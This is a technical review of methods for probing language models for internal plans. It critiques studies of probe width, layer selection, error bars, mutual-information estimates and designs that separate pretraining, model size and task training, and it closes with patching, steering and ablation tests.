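The benchmark, ACPBench-Hard, has 1,040 questions in eight tasks, such as listing the actions that are possible now or naming a fact that can never become true. The team tested open models of different sizes and used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate two difficulties for each question. One concerns single actions and their immediate effects, and the other concerns which situations are reachable at all. In their statistical model, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

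σ(θ₁ᵢ − b₁ⱼ) × σ(θ₂ᵢ − b₂ⱼ)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

Linear probes then predicted b₁ and b₂ from the hidden states of two pretrained models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. Each probe was trained on seven tasks and predicted the difficulties in the eighth. The table gives the mean squared error.

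| Input to the probe | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Which task the question belongs to | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Problem features alone | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Hidden states with those features removed | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Hidden states with shuffled difficulties | 3.99 | 4.24 |

The second row is less informative than it looks because the eighth task never appears in training. A probe given only the task's identity can do little better than guess the average difficulty of the other seven, so its error of 4.00 is this study's equivalent of always giving the most common label. Compared with that baseline, hidden states reduced the error by 18% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger one, while problem features alone reduced it by only 5%.

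Huang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty signal goes beyond problem features and strengthens with model size. The fourth row supports the first claim but not the second. For that row, they removed from the hidden states everything a linear function of the problem features could predict. The smaller model's error hardly changed, but the larger model's rose from 2.72 to 3.60, and its advantage over the smaller one disappeared. That advantage may have come only from representing the size and shape of the problem more clearly.

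Removing features to set a baseline can remove too much. The four features removed here were the number of actions, the number of predicates (the kinds of fact a problem uses), an estimate of how many choices each state offers, and the length of the plan. Finding the plan's length normally requires solving the problem, so it isn't a surface feature. A model that had worked out a plan would probably represent its length, and this baseline would remove that along with the surface cues. For a planning probe, researchers should separate features that anyone could count in the prompt from those that only a planner could compute.

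The errors also have no confidence intervals. Part of each question's difficulty is a value shared by all 130 questions in its task, so for that part the 1,040 questions provide only eight data points. The difference of 0.23 between the two models in the fourth row could easily be noise.

### Hidden states of different widths

The models in a planning comparison can differ in width by a factor of 32, from 128 in Xu and colleagues' small network to 4,096 in Llama-2-7b. A linear probe with two possible labels has one weight for each entry of the hidden state, plus a constant. To fit N training examples exactly, it has to satisfy

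w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i from 1 to N

where yᵢ is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. That is N equations with d + 1 unknowns, where d is the width. If N is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are.

A probe on the small network can fit any labeling of 129 examples, and a probe on Llama-2-7b any labeling of 4,097. With 2,000 training examples, the Llama probe can fit even random labels perfectly, while the small network's probe has to find a real pattern to do well even on the training set.

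Held-out accuracy protects against memorization, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. Many solutions for the wide probe fit its training data perfectly, and its accuracy on new problems depends heavily on which one training produces. The probe may overfit and underestimate the pretrained model, or the extra entries may give it more cues than the small network's probe has. The shuffled row in the Qwen table may show overfitting. The larger model's hidden states have 5,120 entries, its probe was trained on at most 910 questions at a time, and with shuffled difficulties the probe did worse than guessing the average.

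The most reliable remedy is more examples, which are easy to produce when a program generates the problems and labels. Ten examples per entry in the hidden state would mean about 40,000 for Llama-2-7b. At two bytes per number, the hidden states for one layer and position would take about a third of a gigabyte. Both probes should be trained on the same 40,000 problems, even though the small network's probe needs fewer.

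Regularization also helps by adding a penalty such as λ‖W‖² to the training loss, which keeps the probe's weights small. The right λ depends on the width and scale of the hidden states, so using one value for both models would favor one of them. It's better to rescale every hidden-state entry to the same spread, try the same range of λ for both probes, and choose each probe's λ on validation problems.

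A third approach is to reduce both models' hidden states to the same number of dimensions. The reduction must not use the labels. If researchers train a linear projection from 4,096 entries to 128 together with a linear classifier, the combination is still a linear function of all 4,096 entries, and with two labels it can fit as many examples as before. A random projection avoids this problem, as does principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most. But both can discard the plan, especially if a pretrained model stores it in a direction with little variation. If the pretrained model's probe still does better after the reduction, its advantage probably doesn't come from width. If the advantage disappears, we can't tell whether the projection removed the unfair benefit of width or real information about the plan.

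Whatever the remedy, a learning curve shows whether it has worked. Researchers train each probe on 250 examples, then 500, 1,000 and so on, and plot the held-out accuracy. If the curves for both models have leveled off, the number of examples is no longer distorting the comparison much. If the pretrained model's curve is still rising, its final score is an underestimate. The description length adds up much the same information in one number, so a wide probe that learns slowly at first affects it too.

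I would use more examples and separately tuned regularization as the standard method, publish the learning curves, and keep projection as a secondary check.

### Matching layers and token positions

When a control and a pretrained model have different numbers of layers, it is safer to probe every layer of both and plot accuracy against relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. The usual solution is to compare individual layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 4 of 8 and layer 16 of 32. This would have worked for Karvonen's two chess models, which had the same design and training data. But a pretrained model may use its first layers for tasks that a small control doesn't have, such as combining pieces of words, and its last several layers to prepare its output, so layers at the same relative depth may not be comparable.

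Reporting only the best layer favors the deeper model, because it has more chances at a lucky score. With 500 test problems and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2 points. If the layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of 8 would look about 3 points too high and the best of 32 about 4. Neighboring layers make similar errors, so the actual bias is smaller. To avoid this bias, researchers can choose the layer on one set of problems and report its accuracy on another.

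In the difficulty study, the team chose the layer with the lowest error on the held-out tasks for each model (layer 13 for the 9B model and layer 52 for the 27B model) and reported those same errors. This makes all the hidden-state results look somewhat better than they should.

Another analysis in that study suggests how much selection can affect results. Huang and colleagues selected the 50 hidden-state entries that correlated most strongly with each difficulty. In an early version, probes on those entries beat probes on the whole layer, with errors of 0.79 and 1.98 for the first difficulty. They later repeated the selection within each training set so the held-out task couldn't influence it. The result reversed, with errors of 1.53 for the 50 entries and 1.25 for the whole layer. The later analysis also used a different layer, so selection may not explain the whole change.

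Researchers should define token positions by their role in the problem, such as "the last token of the query", rather than by counting from the start, because different tokenizers can split the same problem into different numbers of tokens. If a tokenizer splits a node name into pieces, they should probe the last piece, because a decoder-only model hasn't processed the whole name before then.

Prompts for pretrained chat models also have formatting tokens between the end of the question and the start of the answer. The network can do more computation on the plan at each of these tokens, which a small control without them can't do. Researchers can add the same number of filler tokens to the small model's prompts, or probe both models at the last token of the problem. If the pretrained model can reason in writing before it answers, they should turn this off or probe before the reasoning starts,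 because the written reasoning may already contain the plan.

### Error bars across training runs

A probe score is uncertain both because the number of test problems is limited and because the score depends on the random seed used to train the language model. Papers often report an interval that accounts only for the limited number of test problems, and this interval can be much too narrow.

Suppose five small models differ only in their seeds, and their probes get 58%, 62%, 69%, 71% and 75% of labels right on 2,000 test problems. With that many problems, sampling error makes each score uncertain by only about 2 points either way. But the five scores have a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so a 95% interval for their average of 67% runs from about 58% to 76%. A pretrained model's probe score of 73% would fall within that interval.

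Researchers can repeat the pretrained model's fine-tuning and refit its probe with new seeds, but they can't repeat its pretraining, so its interval will omit the variation between pretraining runs. Testing several pretrained models of similar size would give some idea of this variation, although the models would differ in more than their seeds.

### Varying the probe's power in GPT-OSS-20B

Researchers can also test whether the probe itself is doing the planning by making it more or less powerful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that they asked to move through grid mazes one step at a time.

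They tried to decode the next ten moves from the hidden states at three consecutive tokens, either just before the model began to reason in writing or just after it had finished. Their decoder was a small transformer that reduced each hidden state from 2,880 numbers to 1,024, then read the result with ten learned query vectors, one for each move. It had to predict all ten moves at once, so it couldn't guess each move from the one before, for example by continuing in the same direction.

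The team trained decoders with one, two and four layers on 3,000 trajectories and tested them on 300. They scored each decoder by how often its first N moves were all correct. Using hidden states from after the reasoning, the one-layer decoder got the first move right 50.6% of the time and the two-layer decoder 66.5%. Using hidden states from before the reasoning, they got it right 45.5% and 41.5% of the time. With these earlier states, the two-layer decoder got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time and the first seven 3.8%. For sequences of five or more moves, accuracy was higher with the hidden states from before the reasoning than with those from after it.

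Arghal and colleagues argue that if the decoder were solving the maze itself, a bigger decoder would do consistently better. The four-layer decoder didn't, so they conclude that the plan information comes from GPT-OSS-20B. This is only moderate evidence, because the four-layer decoder may have had too little data to benefit from its greater capacity. It had 3,000 training examples and about 2.9 million weights in the initial reduction alone. An untrained copy of GPT-OSS-20B, or the same decoder reading the text of the maze, would test the explanation more directly.

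The baseline for guessing is also too low. It is 0.25ᴺ for N moves, or 0.1% for five moves, but real routes contain long straight stretches. If a third of them began with five moves in one direction, and all four directions were equally common, always guessing "up" five times would be right 8.3% of the time, more often than the two-layer decoder. A better baseline would always guess the most common sequence of moves, or predict the moves from the positions of the agent and the goal.

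The score for the first move is a useful check on the decoder. After reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, so the hidden states just before its answer almost certainly contain that move. The decoder still missed it a third of the time. The decoder's poor scores on later moves are therefore weak evidence that the model hadn't planned them.

The study also compared linear and nonlinear probes for the contents of the grid. Each probe received a hidden state h and the coordinates (x, y) of one square, and predicted whether that square held a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing. On 11-by-11 grids, the nonlinear probe got 75.7% of squares right and the linear one 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues take this to suggest that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but the input format makes the task nearly impossible for a linear probe. Its score for each label has the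 form

w · h + ux + vy + c

so a change in h raises or lowers the score of every square by the same amount. The square with the highest score for "agent" is the same one in every grid of a given size, even if the hidden state contains the agent's exact coordinates. The Othello studies avoided this problem by giving each square its own weights.

### Measuring mutual information without a probe

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found probes inconclusive. They trained a 24-layer transformer from scratch on sentences from an artificial grammar, then fitted nonlinear probes to predict the tokens it would write later, using the hidden states from every layer and every position in the prompt. The probes clearly beat guessing only for the next token. A second set of probes, which predicted later hidden states, had almost the same error no matter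 how far ahead they predicted.

The size of the input may explain part of this, since each probe received as many as 590,000 numbers (up to 24 positions, 24 layers and a width of 1,024). A simpler probe often does better on new examples, although Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that a linear probe couldn't have done better because it is a special case of a nonlinear one. Their argument holds only for how well a probe can fit its training data. The choice of task matters too, because planning far ahead helps a model little on an artificial grammar.

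As an alternative, they measure mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Hidden states have too many dimensions to do this directly. The team therefore trains a network to compress each group of hidden states into one of K codes, from which a second network tries to reconstruct the originals. They count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute

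I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where a is the code for the prompt's hidden states and b the code for the hidden state that produces a later token. The compression never uses planning labels, so no supervised probe can learn the task. In a test where they knew the true mutual information, the method put the cases in the right order.

On the grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On path-finding problems it didn't fall steadily. For paths with two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt's code contained more information about the second node than the first, and the team suggests that the model may work backward from the goal. But the second node also appears beside the goal in the edge list, and this surface cue could explain the result. It could also explain why the prompt's code contained more information about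 a correct path that the model didn't choose than about a decoy path that never reached the goal. Running the analysis on an untrained copy would help separate these explanations.

Mutual information can't exceed log₂ K bits, where K is the number of codes, so its value depends on K. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues recommend comparing values only within one experimental setting. Researchers could therefore compare how the curves for a small control and a pretrained model change with distance, but they couldn't use the values to tell which model contains more information about the plan.

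The compression also discards much of the information in the hidden states, possibly including the plan. For the shorter paths, it reduced about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes, and the reconstruction error was 75% as large as the original hidden states. But the measure would be useless without the compression. If the model always writes its most probable token, the prompt determines everything it will write, so the complete hidden states contain all the information about later tokens whether or not the model has planned them.

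Small samples add another error, because unrelated codes will sometimes occur together by chance. Its approximate size in bits is

(K_A − 1)(K_B − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where N is the number of examples. With 256 codes for the prompt and 64 for the later hidden state, this is 1.2 bits for 10,000 examples and 0.01 bits for a million. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues give the error a negative sign and correct for it by adding this amount. The sign should be positive, since the estimate can never be below zero and must therefore be too high on average when the codes are unrelated. Anyone who uses the correction should subtract it.

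## Separating the effects of pretraining, size and task training

Even with well-fitted probes and good baselines, a difference between the pretrained model's score and the small control model's score cannot be attributed to pretraining alone, because the models also differ in other ways.

### Why the gap has several causes

The pretrained model usually has far more parameters than the small control, with more layers and wider hidden states. It has also been trained on far more text about far more subjects, so the two models differ in both the amount and the content of their training. They may also use different tokenizers.

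Optimization differs too. Fine-tuning usually starts from useful weights and makes a few passes through the planning data at a low learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. A small control model starts from random weights and may need hundreds of passes at a higher rate. Exposure to the task may also differ, because the pretraining data may contain thousands of similar puzzles or nothing in the study's exact format.

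Competence is the hardest difference to control for because it partly results from the others. Suppose the pretrained model solves 99% of the problems after fine-tuning and the small control solves 95%. To match them, researchers could stop fine-tuning when the pretrained model reaches 95%, or compare the probes only on problems that both models solve. Either method helps test whether equally good planners store their plans differently. But if pretraining improves the probe score by making the model a better planner, matching competence removes that part of the effect. Researchers who want to measure the total effect of pretraining should therefore also report the unmatched comparison.

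### A design with four models

Adding two models to the comparison separates three of the causes. The first is a full-size control model, which has the pretrained model's architecture and tokenizer but starts from random weights and trains only on the planning data. The second is the pretrained model after fine-tuning on the same data, which is compared alongside the released version. The probe scores in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

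| Model | Size | Pretraining | Task training | Probe accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small control model | Small | No | Yes | 0.72 |
| Full-size control model | Full | No | Yes | 0.75 |
| Pretrained model, fine-tuned | Full | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| Pretrained model, as released | Full | Yes | No | 0.70 |

A researcher who probed only the small control and the released model would find a gap of −0.02 and might conclude that pretraining contributes nothing. But each row of the table differs from the next in one respect, so the gap splits into three parts:

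0.70 − 0.72 = (0.75 − 0.72) + (0.90 − 0.75) + (0.70 − 0.90)

−0.02 = 0.03 + 0.15 − 0.20

Size adds 0.03, pretraining adds 0.15, and the lack of task training subtracts 0.20. A direct comparison of the two models hid the large benefit of pretraining because only the small model had been trained on the task.

Training the full-size control takes the most compute in this design, so it makes sense to choose a pretrained model small enough to train again from scratch. Both full-size models should have all their weights trained on the same problems. It is fairer to train each model until its accuracy on validation problems stops improving than to give both the same number of updates, which would favor the pretrained model because it starts closer to a solution. The learning rate should be tuned separately for each model, and the length of training should be reported. If the full-size control still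 can't solve the task, the 0.15 mostly shows that one model learned to plan and the other didn't.

The −0.20 also needs careful interpretation, because fine-tuning teaches the format of the problems along with any planning, and a released model may do badly because it fails to identify the task from the prompt. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt can help, but it also moves the problem to a different position in a longer text, which may affect the probe.

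### Why the order of the steps matters

The split above changed the size first, then added pretraining, then removed task training. Other orders can give different answers. Suppose that probes on the untrained copies score 0.42 for the small model and 0.45 for the full-size one. Suppose also that someone pretrains the small model, fine-tunes it, and gets a probe score of 0.80. These invented scores allow two more routes from 0.72 to 0.70:

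| Order of the changes | Size | Pretraining | Missing task training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, pretraining, task training | +0.03 | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| Task training, size, pretraining | +0.03 | +0.25 | −0.30 |
| Pretraining, size, task training | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Every row adds up to −0.02, but pretraining's contribution ranges from 0.08 to 0.25. It is largest when the model has no task training, perhaps because a model learns some of the same things from both kinds of training, such as how to keep different node names apart. It is smallest in the small model, which may not have the capacity to learn everything it could from pretraining.

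The size of the interaction between pretraining and task training also depends on how performance is measured. Accuracy can't rise above 1, so a gain from 0.75 to 0.90 may be harder to achieve than one from 0.45 to 0.70. A common alternative is log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. In log-odds, pretraining adds 1.05 to the full-size model without task training and 1.10 with it, so the interaction that looked substantial in accuracy almost disappears.

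Averaging over all six orders gives one number for each cause, its Shapley value. This requires eight models, including a small pretrained one without task training, and the average would hide that the effects vary. Stating the comparison with the number is clearer, as in "pretraining added 0.15 in full-size models that had also trained on the task."

Differences are also noisier than the scores. Suppose researchers train five copies of each control and repeat the fine-tuning five times, and the scores for each kind of model have a standard deviation of 0.07. The 95% interval for a difference between two averages would be about 0.10 either way. The 0.15 difference for pretraining would be clearly above zero, but the 0.03 difference for size could easily be due to chance.

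### A robot planner with and without pretraining

*LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues, 2026) applies much of this design to a real planning problem, but it measures task success and fits no probes. A four-legged robot has to reach a goal or move an object in a room where obstacles may block the way. The planner receives an instruction and a list of objects with their positions and sizes. It outputs a series of actions, each with a skill (walking or pushing), the object to push, if any, and a target position and heading. The robot carries out the first action, and then the planner runs again.

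The team trained three kinds of planner on about 16,000 examples from simulated scenes:

- **Pretrained and fine-tuned.** This was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices.
- **Qwen2.5 architecture from scratch.** This model used the same tokenizer and the same text inputs and outputs but started from random weights. It had about 201 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion.
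- **Task-specific transformer from scratch.** This model had eight layers of width 512, or roughly 43 million parameters going by its dimensions. It received each object as a single vector instead of as text, and it chose its targets from a grid of positions and angles.

The table shows how many problems each planner solved in a simple geometric simulation. The training data had no examples of the last task, in which the robot must push a blocking object aside, walk to another object and push that one to a goal.

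| Task | Pretrained and fine-tuned | Qwen2.5 architecture from scratch | Task-specific transformer from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 38/40 | 40/40 | 35/40 |
| Walk to an object and push it | 10/10 | 8/10 | 3/10 |
| Push an obstacle aside, then walk | 109/120 | 63/120 | 101/120 |
| Walk, push, walk | 29/30 | 23/30 | 22/30 |
| Push, walk, push (not in training) | 12/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

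On the largest set of problems, the pretrained planner solved 109 of 120, while a planner with the same type of architecture trained from scratch solved 63. The planner trained from scratch was much smaller, and Jetti and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't fully isolate pretraining. The two planners also differed in learning rate and in which weights were trained.

The task-specific transformer solved 101 of the 120 problems, with no pretraining and apparently far fewer parameters. This suggests that most of the gap came from the smaller Qwen model having to learn to read and write the text format. More than half of that model's parameters were vectors for the tokenizer's vocabulary, judging by its dimensions. A small control could also do worse than a pretrained model on a probe because of the text format, so it's useful to train one control on the pretrained model's exact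 text and another on a compact version of the problem.

The pretrained planner's remaining advantage over the task-specific transformer was small but fairly consistent. In three training runs, the planner solved 109, 104 and 103 of these problems, and the transformer solved 101, 97 and 91. The paper gives only one result for the Qwen architecture trained from scratch.

The study also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B without fine-tuning, using a prompt that explained the task and included solved examples. The model solved none of the 120 problems. Comparing it alone with either model trained from scratch would make pretraining look useless, as in the invented example. GPT-5.5, also without fine-tuning, solved 94 of the problems from the same prompt, but it wrote out some reasoning before answering. The effect of omitting task training therefore depends heavily on the pretrained model.

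In the reported run on the task missing from the training data, the pretrained planner chose the right sequence of skills in 24 of 30 problems and completed 12. The task-specific transformer chose the right sequence in all 30 but completed none, because after moving the obstacle it sent the robot toward the final goal instead of the object it had to push. Comparing the order of skills would therefore favor training from scratch, while comparing target positions would favor pretraining. Planning probes could show the same reversal depending on which label they are trained to predict, so results for one label aren't enough to settle whether pretraining helps with planning in general.

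Unequal tuning may also have helped the pretrained planner on this task. The team chose the size of its LoRA matrices by testing five settings on 30 separate problems of the same unfamiliar type. The planner solved 14 with the best setting and 0, 0, 6 and 3 with the others. For the Qwen architecture trained from scratch, the team chose the configuration by its loss on held-out data. If they had chosen one of the two smallest LoRA settings, the pretrained planner might also have solved none of these problems.

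### Pretraining can slow learning in Othello

Pretraining seems less useful when the task has little to do with language. Yuan and Søgaard trained each of their seven models on Othello moves twice, once from pretrained weights and once from scratch. They counted how often a model's top choice for the next move was illegal. The table gives these error rates, in percent, for the four decoder-only models and three sizes of training set.

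| Model | 20,000 games, no pretraining | 20,000 games, pretrained | 200,000 games, no pretraining | 200,000 games, pretrained | 2 million games, no pretraining | 2 million games, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.8 | 32.4 | 13.6 | 19.9 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama-2 | 35.4 | 41.5 | 16.9 | 33.4 | 10.2 | 7.6 |
| Mistral | 34.4 | 30.6 | 17.7 | 18.2 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 20.1 | 23.4 | 9.2 | 10.8 |

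Across all seven models, and including a smaller training set of 2,000 games, the pretrained version did worse in 24 of 28 comparisons. With the full set of nearly 24 million games, every model's error was below 0.1%, with or without pretraining. So pretraining mostly affected how quickly the models learned, usually by slowing them down. Yuan and Søgaard suggest that knowledge from language may interfere with learning the structure of the game.

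Individual numbers in these results may be unreliable. The pretrained Flan-T5's error rose from 25.4% to 45.0% when its training set grew from 20,000 to 200,000 games, which suggests unstable training. The models used default training settings, so some pretrained versions may have had an unsuitable learning rate. The team says it trained only LoRA adapters for Llama-2 and Mistral. If that includes the versions without pretraining, most of their weights stayed random, so they weren't proper full-size controls.

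Still, the results are a useful contrast to those of Li, Nye and Andreas, who found that pretraining helped a lot on text about beakers and household objects. Othello moves have no everyday meaning, and here the models eventually had millions of games to learn from. Planning problems with arbitrary names probably fall between the two. Their symbols are unfamiliar, as in Othello, but reading a list of edges still uses skills that are common in text, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a name.

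Yuan and Søgaard found that the models' board features were closely similar, but they compared only versions without pretraining, each trained on 20,000 games. The similarity is therefore not evidence about pretraining.

### Varying size

The full-size control is one way to measure the effect of size. Another is to compare models of similar design at several sizes. Yuan and Søgaard trained small, medium and large versions of each model from scratch on 20,000 games, and the larger versions made fewer illegal moves.

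Model size predicted performance poorly across different families. In the table above, the GPT-2 trained on 20,000 games without pretraining did better than the three other models, although it was by far the smallest. *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for pretrained models. The models read descriptions of moves between labeled states, such as "Take action M, go to state b", and had to predict the next state. A TinyStories model with 33 million parameters did worse than a Pythia model with 14 million. Training data may explain the difference, since the TinyStories models were trained on simple children's stories and the Pythia models on much more varied text. A model's generation can also matter. In Xu and colleagues' tests on star graphs, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the same depth limit as a 32-billion-parameter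 Qwen2.5 model.

Hanna and Ameisen avoided these problems by studying latent planning in five models from one family, Qwen-3, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On sentences like the one about the accountant, every model got most of the cases that called for "a", the more common article, right, but the two smallest always chose "a". The largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the models in between improved steadily with size.

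The smaller models sometimes made errors even when they could work out the later word. On a similar task with "is" and "are", models below 14 billion parameters could calculate how many dogs were left but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen examined the models using transcoders, extra networks that rewrite the output of each feed-forward network as a combination of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They found features that represented the upcoming word, such as "accountant". When a model had correctly chosen "an", switching these features off made that choice less likely. When it had wrongly chosen "a", making them five times as strong made "an" more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When those models failed on "an", far fewer of these features were active than when they succeeded.

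The mid-sized models therefore had part of the mechanism but didn't use it reliably. A probe might find "accountant" in a model that then writes "a" instead of "an", so probes could start to succeed in models that are still too small for planning to affect their output.

Even the largest model was limited at longer-range planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a correct rhyme. Then, at the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before it didn't make it any easier to reach than the original words did. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the models were looking ahead to the rhyme without properly preparing for it.

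These results are about size in pretrained models. Hanna and Ameisen deliberately chose tasks that the models had probably met during pretraining, so a larger model may do better because it learned more from the same text. Their results therefore correspond to the invented +0.10 effect of size after pretraining, not the +0.03 effect without it. The same limitation applies to Wu, Morris and Levine's finding that the contrast grows with size in Pythia. Each Qwen-3 model also needs its own transcoders, and differences in their quality could affect how many features researchers find.

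Researchers couldn't use the accountant test on a control trained only on planning data, because the control would never have learned what an accountant is. But they could fine-tune every model in a family on star graphs and also train each architecture on them from scratch. Plotting probe accuracy against size would then give one curve for models pretrained on general text and one for models without pretraining. The distance between the curves at each size would be the effect of pretraining, and their slopes would show whether size helps only with pretraining.

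### Varying the amount of pretraining

Researchers can also keep the size fixed and vary the pretraining. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, and saved about 62 checkpoints over a million weight updates. All the checkpoints have the same architecture, tokenizer and width, so none of these can explain a change in a probe's score.

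Linear probes for grammatical labels such as parts of speech made 97% of their improvement in the first 20% of RoBERTa's pretraining. On most tests of facts and common sense, RoBERTa needed more than half of pretraining to reach 97% of its best score. Many reasoning abilities never developed reliably. RoBERTa stayed at chance when comparing the sizes of objects, and it became worse than before training at judging whether something is always or never true. The tests of facts, common sense and reasoning used the model's own predictions instead of classifiers fitted to its hidden states, so only the grammar results come from probes in the sense used here.

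For planning, researchers could fine-tune checkpoints from different stages of pretraining on the same star graphs and probe each one. If the score rose only during the first fifth of pretraining, when RoBERTa learned most of its grammar, the benefit would probably come from basic skills such as telling tokens apart and copying them. If the score kept rising after that, it would suggest that the benefit depends on something that takes longer to learn. Pythia's developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training, so researchers wouldn't need to pretrain a new model.

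Comparing checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of more text, because a later checkpoint has also had more weight updates, and the learning rate usually changes during training. Each series of checkpoints also comes from only one training run. Liu and colleagues varied the pretraining text as well, and concluded that adding more kinds of text mattered more than the amount alone. A planning study could do the same to find out which kinds of text matter, for example by pretraining small models with and without computer code.

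### Task training as an upper bound

A difference between a released model and a fine-tuned one is harder to interpret when the fine-tuned one started from a different model. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* compared Qwen3-32B as released with a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that the researchers had trained on their 12 test tasks by reinforcement learning. They treated the task-trained model as an upper bound on how much planning a probe could find. It had less than a quarter as many parameters as Qwen3-32B and belonged to an earlier generation, so any difference between the two could come from size, pretraining or task training.

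The main result was a similarity between the models. In one task, the models had to write out a count of how often a digit appeared in a sequence, then state whether the total was even or odd. Nonlinear probes were trained to predict the final answer from the hidden states during the count. The table shows the probability the probes gave to the correct answer, with chance at 0.5.

| Point in the written count | Task-trained Qwen2.5-7B | Released Qwen3-32B |
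|---|---|---|
| Third-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Second-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The probe couldn't decode the answer from either model until that model had counted the last digit. Since task training didn't change this, a lack of it probably doesn't explain why the probe found no early answer in the released model. The task is also an extreme case, because a single remaining digit can turn an even count into an odd one.

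The term "upper bound" is too strong because training rewarded the task-trained model for written reasoning, which may reduce its need to work anything out in advance. That model wrote around 1,000 characters per problem and Qwen3 wrote more than 10,000, so the two may also have divided the work differently between written and internal steps.

A second set of probes, which predicted the next eight tokens, did much better on the task-trained model, especially on the counting task and on a path-finding task, where its written reasoning followed regular patterns. Training a model to write in a fixed style makes its text easier to predict even if it plans no further ahead. In the four-model design, the same effect could account for some of the −0.20. A text-only baseline would help check this.

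### What the design can't separate

In the four-model design, the effect of pretraining includes the effect of any planning problems in the pretraining text. A pretrained model may have read Blocksworld solutions, textbook exercises on graphs and computer code that searches for paths. Arbitrary node names and newly generated graphs prevent it from reusing a memorized answer, but it could still use a method it has practiced. If the developers have published the pretraining text, researchers can search it for such material, although a search for exact phrases will miss problems that are worded differently. Retraining the model on filtered text would be a stronger test, but it is very expensive. It also isn't clear where the filter should stop, because thinking ahead helps to predict recipes, travel directions and mystery novels too.

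The second difficulty is that pretraining may only make the planning task easier to learn, since pretrained weights can be a better starting point than random ones even if they contain no knowledge of planning. One test is to keep increasing the full-size control's planning data. If its probe score catches up, as the models' accuracy did in Othello, pretraining reduced the planning data needed but wasn't necessary. Another test is to pretrain a copy of the model on the same text with the words in random order, then fine-tune it on the planning problems. If it does as well as the normal pretrained model, the benefit doesn't depend on coherent text, whether about planning or anything else.

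Neither test cleanly separates learning more easily from already knowing something useful. A model trained on ordinary text learns to find an earlier occurrence of a name and look at what is next to it. On a star graph, the same operation follows one edge. A model that starts with this skill has less to learn and already has part of the solution, so there may be no correct way to divide its advantage between planning ability and easier optimization.

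## Testing whether the models use what the probe finds

A probe can score equally well on a small control model and a pretrained model even if one of them doesn't use the decoded information. On a star graph, for example, one model may choose its first step by tracing back from the goal through the third node of the correct branch. The other may choose its first step by a different method and represent the third node only as a by-product that no later layer uses. Causal tests are needed to distinguish these cases.

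### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. On a star graph, it works like this:

1. Write two prompts with the same edge list but different goals, so that the correct first steps differ.
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save its hidden state at one layer and position.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, but replace the hidden state at that layer and position with the saved one.
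4. Let the later layers finish the computation, and record whether the model now writes the first step toward the second goal.

Researchers repeat the patch at every layer and several positions, using many pairs of prompts. Some patches succeed for trivial reasons. Replacing the goal token's vector before the first layer just gives the model the other problem, and replacing the final token's hidden state after the last layer gives it the other answer. A patch also replaces the whole hidden state, so its success doesn't show that the model used the information the probe decoded.

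Steering is more selective. It adds a vector that represents the change from one label to another. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?* (a different paper from Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?*), calculate this vector as

s = m × (average h for label 2 − average h for label 1)

with m set to 1.5. Averaging over many problems cancels most of what has nothing to do with the label. In star graphs with 100 node names, 40,000 problems would provide about 400 examples of each possible third node. Researchers could take the average hidden state for problems whose third node is 42 and subtract the average for those whose third node is 17. They would then add the difference at the end of a new prompt in which the correct branch goes through 17 and another branch has 42 in the same place. If the model uses the third node to choose its first step, it should now start down the branch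 with 42.

Ablation removes information without putting anything in its place. For a direction u of length 1, the edited hidden state is

h′ = h − (h · u) u

which has no component left along u. If the model relies on that direction, its accuracy should fall.

### Running the same test on both models

Any large enough edit will disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may pick the target branch by luck. Researchers should therefore repeat each test with edits of the same length in random directions. They should report how often the model picks the target branch after the real edit, minus how often it does so after the random ones.

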